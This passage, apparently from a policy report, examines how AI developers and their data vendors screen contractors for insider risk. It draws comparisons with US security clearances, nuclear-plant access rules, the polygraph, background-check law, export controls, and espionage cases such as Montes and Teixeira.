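Monitoring is probably the hardest of the five for an AI company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not treat the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web, although most people on them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A company is unlikely to monitor vendors closely on a platform it doesn't consider risky.

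SA-21 applies to outside developers, the people or firms that build a system for the organisation. They must hold suitable authorisations and meet whatever screening criteria the organisation chooses. NIST mentions clearances, background checks, citizenship and nationality as possible criteria, and suggests looking at who owns the firm and whom it does business with. Checking the firm's business ties is useful for data vendors, since a check on an individual freelancer won't reveal that the vendor also works for a competitor. NIST recommends PS-7 for all systems, but SA-21 only for those where a breach would do severe harm. An agency engineer who repairs training code clearly falls under SA-21. Labellers probably don't, although what they write also shapes the model.

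Both controls let the organisation set its own screening requirements. Neither specifies how many years or which courts a criminal search must cover, so a company can adopt both and still buy the seven-year check that missed the Akhter brothers. FedRAMP, the programme under which the government had approved the brothers' employer, takes its controls from this catalogue.

### What the developers say they do

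Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects its models, but fairly little of it concerns checks on people. In the 2025 report, it said that partners who host its models must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, role-based access, audit logs and "insider threat protections". The list does not mention background checks, though a company could count them as insider threat protections.

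The report also shows why a published policy is limited evidence of what happens at vendors. The eleven months without filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms began in the same month that Anthropic listed its filters against dangerous content as consistent across third-party environments. Anthropic may not have been thinking of those platforms when it wrote the list.

Anthropic is unusually open about which insiders it can't stop. It calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them, and "basic" if they don't, regardless of their skill or backing. A typical labeller is therefore a basic insider, whom Anthropic's standard for protecting the weights is supposed to stop. An agency engineer who can request an hour's access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, and the standard doesn't cover that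 person even if they are clumsy and acting alone.

Until May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It now excludes everyone with a way to reach the weights, though Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The company made the change in May 2025, just before it first put the standard into effect that month.

Anthropic repeated the admission in February 2026, writing that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote this in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* as an example of what leading developers concede. They think even world-class personnel security can't remove the risk, because foreign agents are so difficult to catch.

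In the meantime, Anthropic relies on making access harder to misuse. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This protects against an insider whom no background check would have flagged, unless the second person is also compromised or approves requests without reading them.

Less is public about the other leading developers' checks. According to TipRanks, the Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their screening of staff and recruits over fears of Chinese espionage. The following year, OpenAI added biometric checks at its offices and isolated sensitive information, OODA Loop reports. These measures mainly cover people who apply to the company or come to its offices, and a freelancer working from home for a vendor does neither.

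The companies' safety policies address staff checks less directly. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all recognise insiders as a threat in theirs. Google DeepMind bases its security targets on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the leading states). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. An outsider can't tell from such a target whether anyone checked a particular contractor or vendor employee.

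Secrecy is partly justified, because a dishonest applicant could use a full description of the checks to prepare. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators a confidential annex that describes the checks made before hiring for high-risk jobs. It would also list how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to model versions with weaker filters. California and New York already require developers to describe their plans for managing catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but neither state sets a minimum standard for those plans. Publishing the access counts would probably do little harm, and it would show how many outside workers can use a developer's most dangerous models.

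### What American employers may ask

The main federal law on background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer that buys a report from a checking firm must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. If the employer intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first give them a copy so they can dispute mistakes. This protection is valuable because Lageson and Stewart found many errors in commercial reports, and it delays the employer by only a few days.

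The law may not protect freelancers in the same way. Federal Trade Commission staff have read its employment rules as covering independent contractors, but some federal courts have disagreed, so a cautious vendor follows the rules for everyone.

California, where many leading AI developers are headquartered, has a stricter law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). It covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written consent and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report.

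Critics say that having to share a background report with the candidate defeats checks for foreign influence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that a company shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate it concerns. An agent who reads such a report learns which contacts the investigators found and which they missed.

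This is a real but limited drawback. The consent rules do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so they mainly affect routine checks at hiring. A large developer could also buy the facts from a checking firm and have its own staff assess them. The candidate would then see the facts but probably not the staff's reasoning. A vendor that hires freelancers by the task has nobody to make that assessment. The right to a copy of the report may also be the only way for an honest engineer with relatives abroad to find out that the investigators confused them with somebody else.

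ICRAA also bars background-check firms from reporting most convictions more than seven years after "disposition, release, or parole". If the seven years run from release, a firm working under California's rule could have reported both Akhter convictions when Opexus hired the brothers. Opexus's check also covered seven years, but evidently counted them from an earlier date.

Fair-chance laws restrict when an employer may ask about convictions and what it may do with the answer. California's applies to employers with at least five employees. They must make a conditional offer before asking, and can withdraw it only after considering how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. The applicant then has at least five business days to respond. A developer would find it much easier to justify rejecting an engineer for breaking into a former client's database than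 a labeller for an old robbery.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, that an applicant take a lie detector test. It makes exceptions for certain security firms and drug companies, and for some investigations of a specific loss. Federal agencies may test the staff of contractors who do intelligence or defence work for them. An AI company couldn't avoid the ban by asking its vendor to run the tests, since the vendor is an employer too.

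California also bars employers from asking applicants to disclose their personal social media, except in certain investigations of misconduct. The law defines social media broadly enough to include online accounts and instant messages, so asking the Mythos contractor for a Discord username would probably have been illegal. A general question about belonging to groups that share unreleased models is less clearly forbidden, but a vendor's lawyers might well remove it from the form.

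### Criminal records in Europe

In the EU, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company handle data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The applicant's consent isn't enough by itself. Since national laws differ, a vendor with labellers in ten EU countries may need ten procedures, and in some of those countries it may have no legal basis for checking labellers' criminal records.

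Britain kept essentially the same rule after leaving the EU. Any employer there can ask an applicant for a basic certificate, which shows only "unspent" convictions, meaning those the applicant must still disclose if asked.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to protecting their models against insider threats, as Delaney and colleagues note. A developer can do this through access limits and logging, without knowing anything about a labeller's past. With most European freelancers, this may be the only practical way.

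A clause that obliges a vendor to run checks "where the law permits" can result in very different checks for two people on the same project. The developer may read it as an assurance that everyone has had a criminal record check, when the vendor has lawfully skipped the check for half the staff.

### Citizenship and export controls

Under the US Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer with at least four employees can't reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most people who recently became permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Civil rights law separately forbids larger employers to discriminate by national origin. People on temporary work visas are protected against national-origin discrimination but not against citizenship discrimination. A private developer that took "citizenship" from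 NIST's list of possible criteria and applied it to every job would break the law.

Export controls, by contrast, can require employers to check a worker's nationality. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation in a San Francisco office can therefore require a government licence if one participant is a Chinese citizen. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons here, so a careful employer can usually obey both export controls and anti-discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

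Export controls don't cover most of what a chatbot writes. Just Security argues that they could cover some outputs, particularly from an unreleased model without safeguards. Someone who tests whether such a model can help design a weapon may be the first person to read a controlled answer, and the developer can't know in advance which answers will be controlled. Many data workers also live outside the United States, and if one of them receives a controlled answer, that is an export in the ordinary sense.

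Companies in aerospace and chipmaking handle deemed exports through technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends the same approach for AI developers, except that they should log what people ask and what the model answers. An aerospace firm can log who opens a file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

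If the plan isn't enough, the company must apply for a licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technology. A developer may therefore have to keep its Chinese staff out of certain weapons evaluations, however much it trusts them. This is much easier with 30 employees in one building than with freelancers whose nationality only a recruiter knows.

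### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two AI models by nationality. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everybody.

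The government was reacting to concerns about ways around Fable's safeguards, not to anything a foreign employee had done. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the concerns, and the administration thought Anthropic hadn't taken them seriously. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. If the government was right about the danger, an American user could have exploited those workarounds just as well.

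The Commerce Department's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests it may not have had that power already. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

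On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. The exemption, as quoted by Axios, was for employees, so a foreign freelancer whose data vendor wasn't on the list apparently still needed a licence.

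Four days later the department withdrew all the controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would give the government new models to test before release and work with other companies on a common scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. None of this changed how anyone screens workers. This fits the view that the dispute was about the models' safeguards, and that restricting access by nationality was the available legal tool.

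The withdrawal covered only those two models, but Just Security warns that the government could send a similar letter to any developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need a way to establish their users' nationality. This would be a new and awkward task for data vendors. American employers must verify that their employees may work in the country, but they don't have to do so for independent contractors, and a permit to work in Kenya or Germany doesn't show that the holder is a citizen there.

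### Is nationality a useful screen?

There is a serious security case for considering nationality. A government can pressure citizens abroad through their families at home, and a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Beijing also recruits foreign-trained researchers through programmes such as Qiming. The experts cited in Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage* considered closer screening necessary. A company with controlled technology already has to know who is a foreign person, so it has some of this information on file.

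Nationality, however, is a weak predictor of what any one person will do. Take the earlier example of 10,000 vendor workers, ten of whom want to misuse their access. Suppose that 3,000 of the workers are foreign, including six of those ten. A foreign worker would then be three and a half times as likely as an American to want to misuse access. These figures are invented, and fairly favourable to screening by nationality. A vendor that excluded all the foreigners would turn away 2,994 harmless people to stop six, and the other four would still be at work. About one exclusion in 500 would be correct, compared with about one flag in a hundred for the imaginary check in the earlier example.

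Several of the people in the cases above would also have passed a nationality check. Snowden and Bishop were Americans, as were all 209 people in Herbig's study of espionage. The Akhter brothers came from Virginia. The North Korean IT workers would have passed with their stolen American identities, and a vendor that relied on nationality would have trusted them more than an honest Canadian applicant.

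Screening by nationality would exclude many of the researchers AI developers rely on. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Many of these people have since become American citizens or permanent residents, so a screen that follows the export rules would exclude fewer of them than the figures suggest. But it would treat a researcher who grew up in Beijing and became a citizen last year as no risk, which makes little sense if the worry is pressure on relatives.

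Some administration officials wanted to keep foreign employees away from the most advanced models altogether, The Information reported, but the industry talked them out of putting that in an executive order in June. Researchers turned away by American companies would keep working on AI, and some would presumably take what they know to a competitor in China.

It is better to ask about a person's particular ties than about their nationality. The US rules on military technology already allow this in some cases. An organisation can look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or nationals, and business or financial links there. Such questions might have exposed Ding's Chinese companies if somebody had asked again after 2022, and they apply equally to an American who has taken a foreign government's money. They can still amount to a nationality test, though,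 because nearly everyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents. Whoever reviews the answers has to distinguish a weekly call home from a relationship with an official.

A large developer can train a few people to make that judgement about its own staff. For vendor staff, it would have to pass its questions down the contracting chain to a recruiter in another country. The recruiter would then have to ask the chemist about family, travel and money on behalf of a developer the chemist may never have heard of.

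## How do the strictest vetting systems work, and what have they missed?

A security clearance is the US government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The government asks applicants about their family, travel and money, and it asks contractors the same questions as its own staff. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy. In October 2019 about 4.2 million people were eligible for a clearance, roughly a million of them contractors, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

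The vetting rules for American nuclear power plants are perhaps closer to an AI developer's situation, because a private company decides whom to trust and many of the people it vets work for vendors.

### From sponsorship to decision

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A government agency, or a company the government has already cleared, must sponsor them for a job that needs access. Someone who only wants the access therefore has to get the job first, as they would at an AI vendor.

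The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, usually the SF-86. It asks where the applicant has lived and worked for about the past ten years, and about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, mental health and trouble with the police. Lying on such a form is a federal crime, but Muneeb Akhter did so in 2014. The government is replacing the SF-86 and two related forms with a single, simpler questionnaire. The change has barely begun. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) counts just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026. The council is a group of senior officials who oversee the reform of federal vetting.

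The next step is the investigation. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly search records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, including some the applicant didn't name, whom an employer wouldn't reach by calling only the referees on a CV.

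An official called an adjudicator then makes the decision, using a 2017 directive known as SEAD-4. It has thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities
- finances, criminal conduct and personal conduct, which includes lying to investigators
- alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour and psychological conditions
- past handling of protected information and use of computer systems

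A problem under one guideline doesn't decide the case by itself. The adjudicator also considers how serious and recent it was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. A debt that the applicant disclosed and is paying off counts against them much less than one they hid. Jones notes in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article for a recruitment site for cleared workers, that the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

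A contractor can contest a refusal before an independent hearings office in the Defense Department. The office's lawyers review the government's written reasons before the contractor has to answer them. The office's director told a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises on the security of government contractors, that the lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these statements in one year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. Trained investigators and adjudicators made errors that a lawyer could spot on paper in about one in eleven of these cases, and applicants to AI vendors have no comparable protection.

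### The wait, and starting before it ends

The latest averages for defence contractors, from ClearanceJobs, are in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Deciding a case now takes longer than investigating it. In March 2026 DCSA attributed this to its work on the investigation backlog, which sent adjudicators a large number of finished cases. The current averages cover all cases, while older figures left out the slowest tenth, so the two can't be compared to measure how much the wait has grown. GAO also found that much of the data reported between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait.

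Few projects can wait eight months for an engineer, so the government often lets people start earlier. An agency can make a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and the record checks that tend to find the most, while the full investigation continues. About 80 percent of people in federal vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate includes many jobs that don't involve access to secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

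Letting contractors start work before their full investigation is finished can let in people whom it would have stopped. Jones cites a 2017 Defense Department letter about 486 contractors who were refused a clearance, 165 of whom had already received interim eligibility. In 151 of those 165 cases, the applicant had an existing problem that they hadn't disclosed and that the initial checks had missed. Opexus also seems to have let Sohaib Akhter start before a full investigation was finished.

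### How often the answer is no

The director of the hearings office told the March 2026 meeting that about 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That is probably the best current figure, but it was only a remark, and the published statistics are poor. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021) reports that the Defense Department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019. For fiscal 2021, Jones found only 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases, or 0.2 percent. Many of those cases concerned matters other than clearances, such as suitability for a federal job.

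Intelligence agencies appear stricter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) gives denial rates of 9.2 percent for the NSA, 6.5 percent for the CIA and 0.1 percent for the FBI. The gap between the NSA and the FBI overstates the difference in their strictness. The FBI may drop unsuitable applicants at an earlier stage, without counting those cases as denials.

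ODNI blacked out the denial figures in its report for 2019 and hasn't published a later edition. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. The seven agencies report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders, though they were not a random sample.

Financial problems were among the reasons for refusal for 378 of the 486 contractors in the 2017 letter, or 78 percent. Personal conduct was a reason in 102 cases, drugs in 66, criminal conduct in 63 and foreign influence in only 33. The letter covers part of one year and a particular group of applicants, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

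By contrast, 68 percent of the recent spies in Herbig's study of American espionage received no payment. The clearance system seems to be much better at finding people who owe money than people with divided loyalties. That isn't surprising, because credit agencies keep records of debts and there is no similar record of loyalties. Debt can still be a good reason to refuse a clearance, since it makes a person easier to bribe.

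### Continuous vetting

Until recently, investigators rechecked cleared people only every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, computers now check criminal, financial and other records continuously and send an alert when something changes. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. About 984,000 contractors are under continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs.

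The best evidence that this helps is a set of slides from DCSA (2021), which reports 44,000 valid alerts, most of them about crime or money. About 19,000 of these, or 43 percent, contained information that was new to the agency, although cleared people must report their own arrests and serious debts. On average, the alerts came two years and seven months before the next reinvestigation was due for people with Top Secret clearances, and more than seven years before it for people with Secret clearances. Such alerts are useful when someone gets into trouble partway through a contract, but they would have helped Opexus little before February 2025, because the Akhters' convictions were old.

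But an alert only starts an inquiry. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. These alerts helped push DCSA's total caseload above 152,000, according to the council's supplementary figures, though its main report shows 121,000. Contractors have asked how long it takes to resolve an alert, but DCSA has not published an answer. Meanwhile, some of the people flagged still work in trusted positions. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

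Like any other search of records, continuous vetting also misses what the records don't contain. It would have flagged an arrest of Benjamin Bishop, the contractor in Hawaii, but not his relationship with the graduate student.

### Clearing the contractor's firm

The government also clears the companies that employ cleared contractors. DCSA examines who owns and controls a firm, including any foreign ownership, and the firm's senior managers usually need clearances themselves. DCSA aims to complete 90 percent of these reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. A cleared firm must run a programme to detect insider threats, and it must report suspicious contacts and security violations. If the firm has serious security weaknesses, DCSA can withdraw its clearance, which ends its classified business, whereas a data vendor that does poor checks for an AI company risks at most losing that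 client.

Regular inspections are hard to keep up. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out about 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025. If each review covered a different facility, the average gap between visits would be more than two and a half years. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, though some facilities may need fewer because they hold no classified material on site.

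DCSA documented 815 security violations that year. That figure includes accidents, such as storing a classified file on an ordinary computer, and GAO doesn't say how many were deliberate. DCSA spent about $163 million overseeing firms in 2025. In earlier years it spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year vetting individuals, which suggests checking a firm costs far less than checking everyone in it.

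### Britain's levels

British vetting also needs a sponsor and also depends on the job. The main levels build on one another:

| Level | What it adds | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | identity, right to work, recent jobs, unspent convictions | government staff and contractors |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | a security questionnaire, fuller criminal records and a check of MI5's records | work near public figures or at certain sensitive sites |
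| Security Check | credit and financial history | regular access to secret material |
| Developed Vetting | a long interview, a detailed review of finances and interviews with referees | regular access to top secret material |

The baseline standard is close to the commercial check that an AI vendor might buy, and the British government doesn't treat it as a formal clearance. The Counter-Terrorist Check is the first level that uses information a private company can't obtain. Only Developed Vetting routinely includes an interview, so someone can handle secret material for years without being asked in person why they wanted the job.

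### How nuclear plants vet contractors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its access rules after the attacks of September 2001, as its *Access Authorization* describes. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the current version in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who may enter a plant's protected area without an escort and anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely. A vendor may carry out much of the vetting, but only the plant's operator can grant access, and the operator remains responsible for the vendor's work.

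The investigation starts with the applicant's signed consent. Investigators confirm the applicant's identity, review their full credit history and speak to referees outside the family and household. They contact every employer from the past year and the main ones from the two years before that, and find out what the applicant did while unemployed. The operator uses fingerprints to check the applicant's entire criminal record, with no seven-year limit, so the check would very probably have found the Akhters' federal convictions.

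Every applicant takes a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores cause concern and everyone in the most critical jobs. These checks are meant to find signs of mental disturbance that could make a person unreliable, so a calm, well-adjusted spy should pass them. The Swedish military study of psychological assessments also gives some reason to doubt how much such tests predict, although it studied recruits, not reactor staff.

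The requirements after hiring are probably more useful. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour, passes an exam on it and takes a refresher each year. They must report any concern about a colleague to a reviewing official, who must reassess that colleague's access. If the official has reason to doubt the person's reliability, access stops during the inquiry. Workers must also report their own arrests, and the official must consider each report the day it arrives.

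Other checks recur on a schedule:

- Supervisors review each person every year, and must interview anyone they don't see often enough to judge.
- Criminal and credit checks recur at least every five years, or every three for critical jobs, which include administering the plant's computer networks.
- People in those critical jobs repeat the psychological assessment within five years.
- Managers re-approve the list of people who may enter the most sensitive areas at least every 31 days.

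A worker who spends more than 30 days outside such a programme loses access and must requalify. This rule would suit freelance work quite well, since freelancers often leave one project and return months later.

### Rejected at one plant, known at all of them

Nuclear operators tell each other which workers they have refused. If one plant has denied a worker access or ended it for cause, no other plant may let that worker into a protected area, even with an escort, until the worker has gone through the full initial process again. When somebody discovers new information about a worker, operators must share it that day with every plant where the worker has access. Hiding an earlier refusal is sufficient grounds for an operator to deny an applicant access.

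If plants didn't share refusals, a determined applicant could keep applying to others. Suppose each plant independently had an 80 percent chance of catching this applicant. A single application would succeed 20 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one success in five applications would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Real plants make similar checks, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent, and the benefit of trying again would be smaller. Sharing still removes most of that benefit, because the second plant knows about the first refusal from the start.

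The same arrangement can spread a mistake through an industry, and a welder who only works at reactors could lose a livelihood over a false record. Applicants are therefore allowed to see and correct their records, learn the grounds for a refusal and ask for an impartial review by managers who weren't involved. Operators are not allowed to record a refusal when access lapses only because a check ran late. These protections probably make the sharing more accurate as well as fairer, since applicants are often the first to notice an error.

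The system for clearance holders in defence work is less complete. Agencies share clearance records, and within the Defense Department a cleared person can usually move to another organisation in about two days. But contractors complained in March 2026 that a policy on sharing information about insider threats had been under development for more than three years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replied that the policy was awaiting the director's signature.

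Operators must also check the people and companies that do the vetting. Anyone who collects or handles background-check information must pass a background check too. The operator audits off-site vetting contractors and their subcontractors about once a year, and may arrive unannounced and take away copies of documents. An AI company that accepts a vendor's word that everyone passed has none of these rights unless it negotiates them.

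### The polygraph

The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies add a polygraph test, in which an examiner measures breathing, sweating and blood pressure while asking questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, is still the most thorough assessment. It found that the tests can tell lies from truth about a specific incident much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Screening is harder, because the examiner doesn't know whether there was an incident and has to ask general questions.

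To show what this means for an agency, the panel imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than most of the research supports, and set the pass mark in two ways:

| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pass mark | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient pass mark | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

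With the strict mark, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, or about one in 200. With the lenient mark, one in 20 of the people who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and stay in their jobs. The problem is the low base rate, as with the imaginary check on AI contractors. The panel judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

Later research hasn't settled the argument. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer studies in 2019 and found that the quality of the evidence had changed little, so the 2003 conclusions still held. A 2021 meta-analysis by Honts, Thurber and Handler was considerably more favourable, but it mainly concerned tests about specific incidents, so it is of limited help in judging screening.

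A better argument for the polygraph is that it has useful side effects. People sometimes admit to things during the interview that no record would have shown, and others may not apply because they expect to fail. The National Research Council accepted that both can happen. But both effects depend on people believing that the machine can detect lies, whether or not it can, so a spy whose handlers have explained its weaknesses will be harder to frighten.

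### A spy who was recruited first

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her career as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In 1984 she had a clerical job at the Justice Department and openly criticised American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and recruited her, according to the FBI. Prosecutors allege that Marta Velazquez, the graduate student whom Cuba had recruited a year earlier, introduced them. Montes then applied to the DIA to get access to secrets, and was already working for Cuba when she started there in 1985.

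Montes is the clearest known example of someone passing strict vetting in order to gain access to information. She used her own name and had a real job history. She was a capable analyst who became one of the government's leading experts on Cuba. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing. She passed a polygraph in 1994.

Investigators could not have identified her as a spy from her openly held opinions, because many loyal Americans shared them. A government that refused clearances to critics of its foreign policy would lose good analysts and still miss spies who kept quiet about their views. Investigators might have found her Cuban contacts by interviewing the right fellow student, but that student had allegedly arranged them.

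A colleague was better at spotting Montes than the vetting was. In 1996 he told a DIA security official that he thought she might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed a record of the matter. Four years later the official heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered the interview. Agents arrested Montes in September 2001, and she received a 25-year sentence. The suspicion was not enough on its own, but it became useful later because there was a record of it to compare with other evidence.

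### Reviews that a contractor allegedly skipped

Vetting can fail because the people paid to do it skip required steps. US Investigations Services (USIS) was for years the largest private firm doing background investigations for the government. In a 2014 complaint, the Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 the company had handed over at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 percent of its cases in that period, without properly reviewing them. Employees allegedly called this practice "dumping".

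USIS was accused of marking files as complete without doing the quality review it had promised for each one. That is a narrower allegation than the common description of the case, which is that the investigations never took place. Some of those files may have been good. Nobody has published how many people got a clearance that a proper review would have prevented. In 2015 USIS and its parent company agreed to give up at least $30 million that the government owed them. No court had found them liable.

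USIS had also reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011. Officials later criticised that investigation, but there is no good evidence that a better one would have predicted what he did.

Prosecutors said the company was motivated by the money it earned from completing cases quickly. AI vendors that run their own checks have a similar incentive. The audits that nuclear operators must make are a reasonable response, provided the auditor opens individual files and repeats some of the work, because a signature confirming a review would have looked fine in 665,000 files.

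### Warnings that stayed in the unit

Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. In 2022 and early 2023 he shared classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with an online group on Discord. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, which makes him more like a curious enthusiast than a foreign agent.

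The government gave him a Top Secret clearance in 2021 despite earlier warning signs. Prosecutors later said he had been suspended from high school over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and local police had refused him a firearms licence because of those remarks. Threatening remarks at 16 are a poor predictor of leaking at 20, so the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight.

The conduct of Teixeira's unit is harder to defend. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The following month supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence he didn't need for his job, and a few months later someone saw him doing it again. Federal agents arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. In December 2023 the Air Force's inspector general reported that some people in the unit had deliberately withheld some of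 what they knew from security officials, fearing an overreaction. If they had reported everything, the leaks might have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Acting on the first warning would have been a simple remedy here, while better vetting at the start might not have helped. A nuclear plant's rules would have required the colleagues to report what they saw and an official to reconsider his access. But the Air Force had reporting rules too. People are reluctant to get a young colleague into serious trouble over something that might be harmless, even when reporting is mandatory. A milder first response might help, such as a temporary restriction that leaves no permanent mark, which the nuclear rules allow. Restricting his account to what network maintenance required would have avoided the dilemma.

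### Estimating a success rate

These three cases are famous because the system failed. When it works, an applicant is refused over debts or foreign ties and takes a job somewhere else, and nobody learns whether they would have become a spy. There is even less record of people who decide not to apply. No published study seems to estimate what share of would-be spies clearances stop. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of investigations.

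The small number of known spies doesn't prove that vetting works. Herbig found 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. With about four million people holding clearances, that is less than one new known spy per million people per year, even counting those of the 67 who held no clearance. Vetting could explain the low rate, but it could also be low because few people want to spy or because many spies haven't been caught.

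Suppose the government turns away about 5,700 people a year, as the Defense Department did in the late 2010s, and that each would otherwise have held a clearance for ten years. At any time, about 57,000 people would then be missing from the cleared workforce. The number of spies this prevents depends on how likely those people were to spy, which nobody knows.

| How likely the people turned away are to spy, compared with those cleared | Known spies prevented |
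|---|---|
| equally likely | about one every 30 years |
| 10 times as likely | about one every 3 years |
| 100 times as likely | 3 or 4 a year |

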